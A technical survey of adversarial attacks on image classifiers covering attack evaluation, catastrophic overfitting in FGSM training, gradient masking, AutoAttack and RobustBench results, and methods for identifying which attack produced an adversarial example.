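- Use the same images, and state whether errors without an attack count as successes. One CIFAR-100 model in the study by Shirian and colleagues misclassified 2,408 of 10,000 test images to begin with, so an attack that did nothing would score 24% if these counted.
- Use the same goal and loss when comparing search methods. Trying every wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted attack, but it also uses more computation.
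- Count all forward and backward passes, including those for restarts and for the search over c or ε. Then double the number of steps and check whether the success rate rises.
- Give each attack a similar amount of tuning, on images that are not part of the final test. Carlini and colleagues also recommend at least one check with random starts, and mention ten as an effective number.
- Name the library, its version, the settings and the batch size, and keep the best point that each attack finds.
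- Plot success against budget until it reaches 100%, and save the result for each image. The curve can expose a plateau like C&W's, and the individual results show whether two attacks miss the same images.

Comparing results from attack ensembles requires the same care. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses AutoAttack without FAB, on the grounds that FAB is much weaker, and tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. This difference is much smaller than the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack, but it is about half the gap between the margin-loss attack and AutoAttack on CARD's WideResNet.

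## Does resisting one attack mean resisting others under the same bound?

A network trained on PGD examples usually resists other attacks with the same bound nearly as well as it resists PGD. But a network trained on FGSM examples can correctly classify 87% of images attacked with FGSM and none of those attacked with PGD at the same ε.

### The argument for training on PGD

In the form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues proposed, the aim is to find network weights θ that solve

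min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the bound can cause. If training makes it small enough on an image, no attack with that bound can change the label, whatever algorithm it uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. PGD finds a point with high loss in the ball, but another point may have a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses when restarted from points throughout the ball. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power.

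Similar losses from many starting points could also mean that PGD got stuck every time. PGD reached much higher losses on ordinary networks, so the attack itself worked, but a defence could still interfere with it. Mądry and colleagues therefore also tested their PGD-trained networks with other attacks. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

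| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 | – |
| Margin-loss PGD | 94.0 (40 steps) | 46.8 (30 steps) |

On MNIST, a single 40-step run of PGD lowers accuracy by 2.4 points more than FGSM, and a longer PGD attack with 20 restarts lowers it by another 3.9. Even when different runs reach similar losses, a small difference can change the label of an image near the decision boundary. PGD with a margin loss is slightly weaker than ordinary PGD on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though it runs for ten more steps on CIFAR-10.

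The CIFAR-10 network was trained on seven-step PGD, and running the same attack for 20 steps lowers its accuracy by another 4.2 points. RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' defence at 44.04% under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. This is less than two points below their 20-step PGD result from 2017, so the conjecture has held up well for this defence.

### Training on FGSM

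When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks had no resistance to PGD. FGSM training is attractive because it needs one gradient step per example instead of seven or more.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that such networks often become robust at first, then lose that robustness within a few epochs (passes through the training data), which they named catastrophic overfitting. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in percent. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

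| Training attack | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

A random start makes FGSM training work, unless the step is so large that every pixel value ends at the edge of the ball again. The best FGSM version trained in 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD.

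Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one FGSM-trained network through the collapse, at about epoch 23. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% as FGSM examples became almost harmless to it. Anyone who tested this network only with FGSM would conclude that its robustness had doubled.

### A loss that bends inside the ball

Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises by 4t(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the budget used. The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM takes a full step to t = 1, where the loss is back at its starting value. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches t = 0.5 after two steps and stays there, where the loss is 1 higher than at the start.

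FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point that FGSM reaches. A network can achieve this with a loss that rises inside the ball and falls again at the edge, which leaves it as vulnerable as before to the points in between. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that PGD's changes to pixel values tended to lie between zero and the limit on a collapsed network, but near the limit on one that had not collapsed.

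Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM training fails because its examples lack variety. FGSM changes each input value by −ε, 0 or ε, while a random start adds changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples in which they had pushed every change out to −ε or ε. The resulting networks kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training. Intermediate changes are therefore unnecessary if the training attack finds a harmful combination of −ε and ε changes.

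Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a step of 1.25ε and clipping to the ball, the average L2 norm is about what it would be if every value changed by 7/255 instead of 8/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of that length, so FGSM is more accurate over the shorter distance. To check this, they removed the randomness and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, close to the 45.60% for random starts and well above the 36.35% for full-length FGSM steps.

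If this is right, random starts should stop working at larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM training with random starts worked up to a budget of 9/255 but left the network with 0% accuracy at 10/255. Longer training also brings the problem back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts only delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Even two-step PGD training can collapse at larger budgets.

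The one-layer network described earlier, in which a single edge-detecting filter caused the collapse, shows where the curvature comes from. On an unaltered image, most of the filter's outputs are negative. The network sets negative outputs to zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. A little random noise pushes nearly half the outputs above zero, and the gradient then depends on a largely different set of outputs. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted outputs are active on the original image and 50 on the noisy one, with 2 active on both. For a network with only this filter, the cosine between the two gradients is 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14.

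Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks. They did show that controlling the curvature prevents it. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is random noise within the bound. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. It takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Not every network needs it, since FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 even without the penalty.

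### The collapse, batch by batch

Researchers are still investigating why training moves towards such a network. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

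The two attacks' perturbations began to point in different directions before the model's accuracies against them diverged. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, the cosine similarity between the training attack's perturbation and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32. A researcher who measures only once per epoch would miss this warning.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights. The averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones. On the paths measured after the collapse, accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the drift barely affects the training loss, so training does not reverse it.

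The nearly flat training loss is surprising, given how sharply FGSM accuracy rose in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run. One possible reason is that Pan used label smoothing, which trains the network to assign some probability to the wrong classes. With as much smoothing as Pan used, even a perfect classifier has a loss above 1.4, so any improvement looks small in percentage terms.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. This doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. Pan applied it to a method that also keeps the logits for original and attacked images close together. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none of four did with them, though Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse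 rate as high as 53%.

Other recent work describes the collapse in terms of what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely lost the features it had used for several classes at once. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network responds to a trigger pattern planted in its training data. Both accounts are compatible with a strongly curved loss. The problem is still common enough that *SORA* (2026) sorts the proposed remedies into families, such as adding noise to the training examples or adapting the step size.

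### When gradients mislead PGD

On a collapsed network, FGSM fails because the gradient at the original image is misleading, but PGD succeeds because it takes more steps. PGD also fails on some other networks because of gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist within the bound but the gradients don't lead to them.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. An image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the correct class leads by

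0.5 + 4a + 3b

where a and b are the changes to the pixels after rounding. The L-infinity budget is 0.08. Without the rounding, FGSM would lower both pixels by 0.08 and cause an error, with a lead of −0.06.

With the rounding, a tiny change to a pixel has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM stays where it is. PGD stays at its random starting point and succeeds only if both pixels start below 0.45, which happens in about one run in 28. But the adversarial example still exists, because lowering both pixels to 0.42 makes them round to 0.4, and the lead drops to −0.2.

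Square Attack can find it because it tries large changes and uses only the resulting scores. If it starts with the first pixel lowered and the second raised, the lead is 0.4. Lowering the second pixel too reduces the lead to −0.2, so the attack keeps that change and succeeds. It can work without a slope as long as the scores differ between the points it tries.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can have this effect, with a countermeasure for each:

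- Operations such as rounding can make the gradient zero, undefined or wrong. The attacker runs the defence normally to compute the output, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In the two-pixel example, treating the rounding as if it did nothing gives the gradient (4, 3), and FGSM succeeds in one step.
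- Randomness in the defence makes the gradient vary from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- A defence that passes the image through a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable, to avoid differentiating through the whole chain.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from one 2018 conference, under the bounds that each defence's inventors had chosen. Seven depended on masked gradients. Under attack, six of these kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy at a bound of 0.031 (about 8/255), and Athalye and colleagues concluded that it did not mask gradients.

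They also list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger ε doesn't lead to many more successes.

All five tests compare the results of attacks, so a badly run attack can also make a network fail them. A network can also pass all five and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects to researchers treating the tests as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the tests may not cover every case.

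Masking also depends on the attack's strength. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the network appeared to keep 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255, so the short attack could not reach the 8/255 limit from the original value.

### Four attacks with different weaknesses

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, guards against such failures by running four attacks with the same bound.

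| Attack | Standard setting | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | a badly chosen fixed step size |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | gradients that vanish because the logits are large |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | reliance on maximising a loss, since it looks for the nearest boundary |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | reliance on gradients |

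Croce and Hein thought researchers overestimated robustness because they tuned their attacks badly and relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. They therefore built AutoAttack as a set of attacks that need no tuning for each defence and that differ in what they optimise and what information they use.

The benefit of combining attacks depends on whether they miss the same images. Suppose half of 1,000 images have an adversarial example within the bound, and each of two attacks misses 10% of those 500. If both miss the same 50 images, 550 images survive both attacks, and one in 11 of them is vulnerable. If their misses are independent, only 5 vulnerable images survive both attacks, or one in 101 survivors. Two versions of PGD are likely to share more of their misses than PGD and Square Attack do.

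Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the reduction was more than 10%. Some defences had almost no robustness. RobustBench still lists four published CIFAR-10 defences that classify 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but have an AutoAttack accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35%.

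The ranking of attacks can reverse on models with masked gradients. APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models when both used cross-entropy. Most of the exceptions were models that masked their gradients, where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. A step that large can move a value from one side of the ball to the other, so PGD depends less on the fine detail of the loss.

### The gaps now

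RobustBench publishes AutoAttack results but no PGD results, so it doesn't directly show the gap between the two for its leading models. Some papers, however, report PGD accuracy for models that also have an AutoAttack result. The table gives accuracy in percent for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. NuAT and LIET are earlier fast adversarial training methods that Pan compares with the new method.

| Model | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
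|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 45.8 (20 steps) | 44.04 | 1.8 |
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM with random starts | 46.06 (50 steps, 10 restarts) | 43.21 | 2.9 |
| CARD's WideResNet | 57.83 (20 steps) | 54.33 | 3.5 |
| Pan | 54.63 (50 steps) | 50.45 | 4.2 |
| NuAT | 54.63 (50 steps) | 50.10 | 4.5 |
| LIET | 55.97 (50 steps) | 49.99 | 6.0 |

The top two rows combine a paper's own PGD result with the leaderboard's AutoAttack result. Accuracy without an attack differs by up to half a point between the two sources, so the weights may not be identical.

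The gap between PGD and AutoAttack results is large enough to change a ranking. Under PGD, LIET leads the other two fast methods by 1.3 points, but under AutoAttack it comes last of the three. Much of the gap may come from PGD's loss function. On CARD's WideResNet, switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss closed two thirds of it.

The leading RobustBench model has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the gap between its PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is in the same range as those in the table, its PGD accuracy would be between 75% and 80%. This is only a rough guess, because the model is much larger than those in the table and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

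RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a stronger attack. As of April 2026, the two numbers differed for 16 of the 99 entries in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, and by more than 0.2 percentage points for only five. The numbers may match for the other models only because nobody has tried a specialised attack on them.

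The largest difference is for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Its accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% after one run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. So a standard ensemble may contain the right kind of attack but not run it for long enough.

Four other entries add a component to an existing robust model. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the model's internal features, and the neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares each result, in percent, with the original model's.

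| Addition | Original model, AutoAttack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Every addition seems to improve robustness under AutoAttack, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under the best known attack each modified model is less robust than the original was under AutoAttack. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was APGD with BPDA, so the apparent gain came from gradients that AutoAttack could not use. For the neural ODE block, the stronger attack was AutoAttack plus APGD examples made on the original model. The 75.28% given earlier for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is the AutoAttack result in the top row, and that model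 ranks second under the best known attack.

These attacks all used the same bound as AutoAttack. RobustBench treats AutoAttack as complementary to attacks designed for a particular defence, and invites people to submit results from those attacks.

### Reading agreement between attacks

The gap between two attacks depends on the model as well as on the attacks. Before the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. After it, the model's accuracy under the two attacks differed by 87 points. The algorithms and the bound stayed the same, but the loss inside the ball went from nearly linear to strongly curved.

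Close agreement between FGSM and PGD therefore suggests that the loss is nearly linear inside the ball, in which case a single step can find most of the adversarial examples. Neither such a model nor a collapsed one, where FGSM is at its worst, shows how much stronger PGD is in general.

Attacks can also agree because they share a weakness. FGSM and three-step PGD both wrongly indicated that Pan's collapsed network was highly robust. Even ten-step PGD is not always enough, since one of Pan's runs kept high accuracy against it on the validation images while losing its robustness on the test images. Agreement with the attack used in training is especially weak evidence, because the network may have adapted to that attack.

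For very small networks, an exact calculation can prove whether an image has any adversarial example within the bound. Wong and colleagues did this with mixed-integer programming for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, one trained with PGD and the other with FGSM from random starts. Against PGD with ten restarts, the networks' accuracy was 97.66% and 97.53% respectively, and the exact figures were 96.7% and 96.8%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples for at most about 1% of the images. FGSM training, which takes less computation, had protected the network about as well as PGD training. At ε = 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, the exact calculation took too long to finish.

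Pan compared larger networks by which images they still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Among models that had not collapsed, the average rank correlation was 0.82 despite their different training methods, so mostly the same images were hard for them. For collapsed models it was 0.386. A new defence that resists an attack on a very different set of images from other robust models may have a new source of robustness, but on this evidence it is worth checking for masked gradients first.

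## Can one tell which attack made an adversarial example?

It is often possible to tell which attack made an adversarial example. Researchers have trained neural networks to classify examples by attack, with accuracy that can exceed 99% when the network is given the exact perturbation. Attacks therefore produce distinguishable perturbations even when they share a bound, though the differences may be quite superficial, such as the share of pixel values that changed by exactly ε.

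A company that finds an adversarial example aimed at its model may want to know which tool the attacker used and how much access the attacker had. DARPA, a US defence research agency, has funded research on identifying attacks through its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme.

In nearly all the studies, researchers attack many images with several algorithms, label each result with the algorithm's name, and train a second network, the recogniser, to predict the label. They then test the recogniser on new images.

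### Recognition from the attacked image

Dotter, Xie and colleagues made one of the first attempts in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021). They ran FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner against an AlexNet, a VGG16 and a ResNet-50, then used a small convolutional classifier to identify the attack from the attacked image alone. Guessing among the three attacks would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the range of the classifier's accuracy over the three attacked networks.

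| Attacks to tell apart | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM L2, DeepFool L2, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 70% to 78% | 66% to 78% |
| FGSM L-infinity, DeepFool L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 50% to 58% | 99% to 100% |

In the L2 comparison on CIFAR-10, the recogniser identified 97% to 99% of the FGSM examples but could barely distinguish DeepFool from Carlini-Wagner. Its overall accuracy was 70% to 78%, and it would have reached 67% by always identifying FGSM and choosing at random between the other two. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are both minimum-norm attacks, while FGSM makes a change of fixed size.

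Dotter and colleagues recognised that their network might be responding only to the size of the perturbations. To test this, they grouped the perturbations by size, but the groups contained such unequal numbers of examples from each attack that the result was inconclusive.

In a separate test, the recogniser had to tell apart FGSM examples made with L-infinity budgets of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2. On MNIST, its accuracy was 32% for all three attacked networks, which is no better than guessing. The budget should be easy to find, because FGSM either leaves a black background pixel black or brightens it by exactly ε, so the recogniser probably failed to learn the task. Low accuracy in any of these studies is therefore weak evidence that two attacks are alike.

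### Recovering the perturbation

Recognising an attack from the image alone is difficult because an image contains far more variation than the perturbation added to it. To measure this difficulty, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained one recogniser on attacked images and another on the same images together with their true perturbations. Both classified the images into six classes: PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner in L2 and in L-infinity, a patch attack that changes only a small square, and no attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 57.5% from the images alone and 94.2% when the recogniser also received the perturbations.

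Computing the true perturbation requires the original image, which a defender usually doesn't have. Souri and colleagues therefore estimate it, using a system called REDRL:

1. A reconstruction network takes the attacked image and produces an estimate of the original.
2. The system subtracts this estimate from the attacked image. The residual is its estimate of the perturbation.
3. The recogniser receives the residual and the attacked image and predicts the attack.

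Both networks train together on the loss

L = L_attack + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.1 · L_feature + L_class

L_attack is the recogniser's cross-entropy loss. L_pixel is the absolute difference between the reconstruction and the original image, and L_feature is the distance between the internal features that a VGG16 network computes from them. L_class penalises the reconstruction if an ordinary classifier labels it differently from the original.

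On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction network raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on PGD-attacked images from 2.1% to 90.9%. The recogniser identifies the attack from the residuals with 94.2% accuracy, the same as from the true perturbations. Without L_feature and L_class, its accuracy with the residuals is 90.6%.

For Carlini-Wagner L-infinity, the residuals gave slightly higher accuracy than the true perturbations (74.1% against 71.6%). This can happen because L_attack also trains the reconstruction network, so the network is trained to produce residuals that are easy to classify as well as accurate. The system's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well it recovers the perturbation.

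A much simpler estimate of the perturbation needs no training. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, saved each attacked image as a JPEG and subtracted the result from the attacked image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the difference contains part of the perturbation along with some of the image's own detail.

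They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked a single ResNet-50. Their 17 classes came from FGSM, PGD L-infinity, PGD L2 and Square Attack, each at four budgets, plus a patch attack. The recogniser therefore had to identify the budget as well as the algorithm. Its accuracy was 99.4% with true perturbations, 85.05% with JPEG residues, and 55.39% with estimates from compressed sensing, which reconstructs the image from a random subset of its pixels.

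In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of attacks, including Gaussian blur and universal perturbations that work on many images. They trained a network to estimate the perturbations from 13 attacks on ImageNet images, and identified the attack with 80.14% accuracy. The best ordinary image classifier they tried reached 73.20% when given only the attacked images.

| Study and dataset | Classes | Attacked image only | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
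|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele, Imagenette | 17 | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Ambati and colleagues, ImageNet | 13 | 73.2% | 80.1% | – |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. The 54.8% for Imagenette averages four training runs with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, so it is only a rough measure of how much the images reveal about the attack.

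The JPEG method performed especially poorly at small L2 budgets. If an attack spreads an L2 budget of 0.25 evenly over a 224 × 224 image, each value changes by 0.16 of a brightness level, which is too little to store in an 8-bit file. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four PGD classes with L2 budgets between 0.1 and 0.4, accuracy fell from 85.05% to 72.11% with JPEG residues, but only from 99.4% to 97.18% with the true perturbations.

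### Attacks that share a norm and a budget

Overall accuracy can be high because some classes are easy to identify. In the six-class experiment, an unattacked image has a perturbation of zero, and a patch attack's perturbation is zero outside one square. Given the true perturbation, a recogniser can identify both without learning anything about attack algorithms. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner L2 have no ε, which leaves PGD and Carlini-Wagner L-infinity as the only pair with the same bound on the whole image. Both used budgets of 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, and the researchers pooled the results.

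The table gives the recogniser's accuracy on each class, in percent.

| Class | CIFAR-10, true perturbation | CIFAR-10, estimated | Tiny ImageNet, true perturbation | Tiny ImageNet, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 71.6 | 74.1 | 92.7 | 57.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 66.3 |
| DeepFool | 99.9 | 97.4 | 64.0 | 75.3 |
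| Patch | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The recogniser almost never misclassifies a PGD example, while Carlini-Wagner L-infinity is the hardest class for it to identify on CIFAR-10. The two attacks differ in their loss, step rule and strength. Both took 100 steps, PGD with a step size of 0.01 and Carlini-Wagner with a learning rate of 0.005 and c fixed at 5. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 2.1% and Carlini-Wagner L-infinity reduced it to 13.5%. The patch attack left 79% of images correctly classified. The recogniser's data appear to include images that were still classified correctly after the attack, which are not adversarial in the usual sense.

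The Imagenette study gives a cleaner comparison of FGSM and PGD. It ran both at L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels and kept only successful attacks. Given the true perturbations, the recogniser got about 310 of 52,283 test examples wrong. Even if all these errors had been mix-ups between FGSM and PGD at the same ε, they would have affected only about 1.3% of the examples in the eight FGSM and PGD classes, so the two attacks are almost perfectly distinguishable at equal ε.

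But telling them apart may require very little. FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly ε, whereas PGD, which here took 250 steps of ε/100, leaves many values in between. Three simple measurements would probably sort all 12 L-infinity classes:

- The largest change gives the budget.
- The share of values at the limit separates PGD from FGSM and Square Attack.
- Square Attack changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction far more often than FGSM does.

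Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, also compared FGSM and PGD at equal budgets, along with Carlini-Wagner L2. They trained one network to predict the attack, the attacked model and the attack's main setting together. On ImageNet, its predictions of the attack algorithm were 99.78% accurate. When FGSM and PGD were the only candidates, accuracy was 99.93% to 99.97%, depending on which networks the researchers attacked.

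Those budgets ran from 10/255 to 200/255. The smallest is two and a half times the usual ImageNet limit, and the largest covers more than three quarters of the brightness range. PGD took steps of 10/255, and every budget was a multiple of that. So unless PGD started from a random point, it could change a pixel value only by a multiple of ten brightness levels, except where the result was clipped at black or white. A recogniser could detect that spacing without detecting any deeper difference between the algorithms.

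*Uncovering Distortion Differences* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers the most closely matched comparison. It compared attacks that had access to the model's gradients, its scores or only its predicted label. Within each norm, the attacks had the same limit, and the study kept only the images on which every attack succeeded within it. The recogniser therefore couldn't tell the attacks apart by which images they had succeeded on.

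| Access | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
| Scores | ZOO, which estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time | Square Attack |
| Label only | Boundary, which walks at random along the decision boundary towards the original | HopSkipJump, which estimates the boundary's direction from labels |

A VGG16 recogniser could identify the type of access from the attacked images alone, on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Wang and colleagues then replaced the gradient attack with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 83.40% in L2 and 97.40% in L-infinity, where guessing would give 33%. (AutoAttack includes Square Attack, but it stops at the first success, so on an ordinary network Square Attack would rarely run.)

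Attacks under the same norm limit can still produce perturbations of different sizes. The three L2 attacks are designed to shrink their perturbations, as is HopSkipJump in L-infinity. PGD is not, and its perturbations contain far more values at the limit of 0.03.

### Where the marks come from

Some attacks leave marks that follow from their procedure. Square Attack's perturbations are made of squares, with remnants of the stripes it starts from between them. PGD changes each value in fixed steps, so a histogram of its changes has separate bars. HopSkipJump's changes have a smooth, roughly bell-shaped distribution within the same limit.

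Carlini-Wagner's perturbations tend to concentrate on the object. In one picture of a horse, 96.40% of Carlini-Wagner's perturbation fell inside a box that Wang and colleagues drew around the animal, compared with 79.51% for Boundary and 69.25% for ZOO. They drew boxes on 50 CIFAR-10 images, five from each class, and Carlini-Wagner's perturbations again tended most strongly to stay inside them. These percentages depend on the size of the box, because a box that covers 70% of the picture would contain about 70% of an evenly spread perturbation. The ranking is more informative, since all three attacks are measured with the same box on each image.

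To find out why Carlini-Wagner behaves this way, the researchers built two variants of it. One estimates the gradient from the model's scores instead of computing it. The other starts from a random noise image that the model already misclassifies, which is much farther from the original than PGD's random starts. They then trained recognisers on three comparisons.

| Attacks to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
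|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, the estimated-gradient variant, the random-start variant | 96.03% | 33% |
| ZOO, the estimated-gradient variant | 97.62% | 50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, the random-start variant, Boundary | 88.12% | 33% |

Perturbations made with estimated gradients are larger and follow the object less closely. Those made from a random start still cover the object but leave noise in the background, probably because the search never fully removes the initial noise. Boundary, which both starts from a misclassified image and has no gradient, produces the most diffuse perturbations.

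The second comparison isolates the optimiser fairly well because ZOO and the estimated-gradient variant minimise the same objective. ZOO updates a few pixel values at a time, whereas the variant updates all of them, so ZOO's perturbations contain scattered bright pixels. The two attacks also estimate the gradient by different methods, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference.

These tests show that the same algorithm can produce recognisably different perturbations when only its starting point or source of gradients changes. For example, Carlini-Wagner with a random start has the same objective as the standard version, but the recogniser can tell them apart.

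An attack with access to the gradient doesn't necessarily concentrate its changes on the object. Wang and colleagues took the largest tenth of the changes in each L-infinity perturbation and found that 60.38% of them were inside the box around the object for HopSkipJump, which doesn't use the model's gradient, compared with 50.37% for PGD, which does. This may be partly because PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so its steps are the same size on background pixels as on the object. The measure is also hard to apply to PGD. If more than a tenth of PGD's changes are exactly at the limit, they tie for largest, and tiny rounding errors may determine which of them are counted.

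### Effects inside the model

If attacks differ only in surface details, they might still affect the network in the same way. Souri and colleagues examined this with parameter-space saliency, which measures how strongly the loss on an image depends on each filter in the network. For filter k, the saliency is

s_k = | m_k − μ_k | / σ_k

where m_k is the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's weights. The mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k come from the same quantity measured over the validation images. A saliency of 3 means that the gradient is three standard deviations from its usual value, in either direction.

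They sorted the filters within each layer from most to least salient and averaged the profiles over the test set, using only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the profiles for PGD, Carlini-Wagner L2 and the patch attack were highest in the final layers, though they differed in height. DeepFool's was highest in the early layers, and Carlini-Wagner L-infinity's was high in almost all layers. Each attack produced similar patterns on three other networks, with some differences on Tiny ImageNet.

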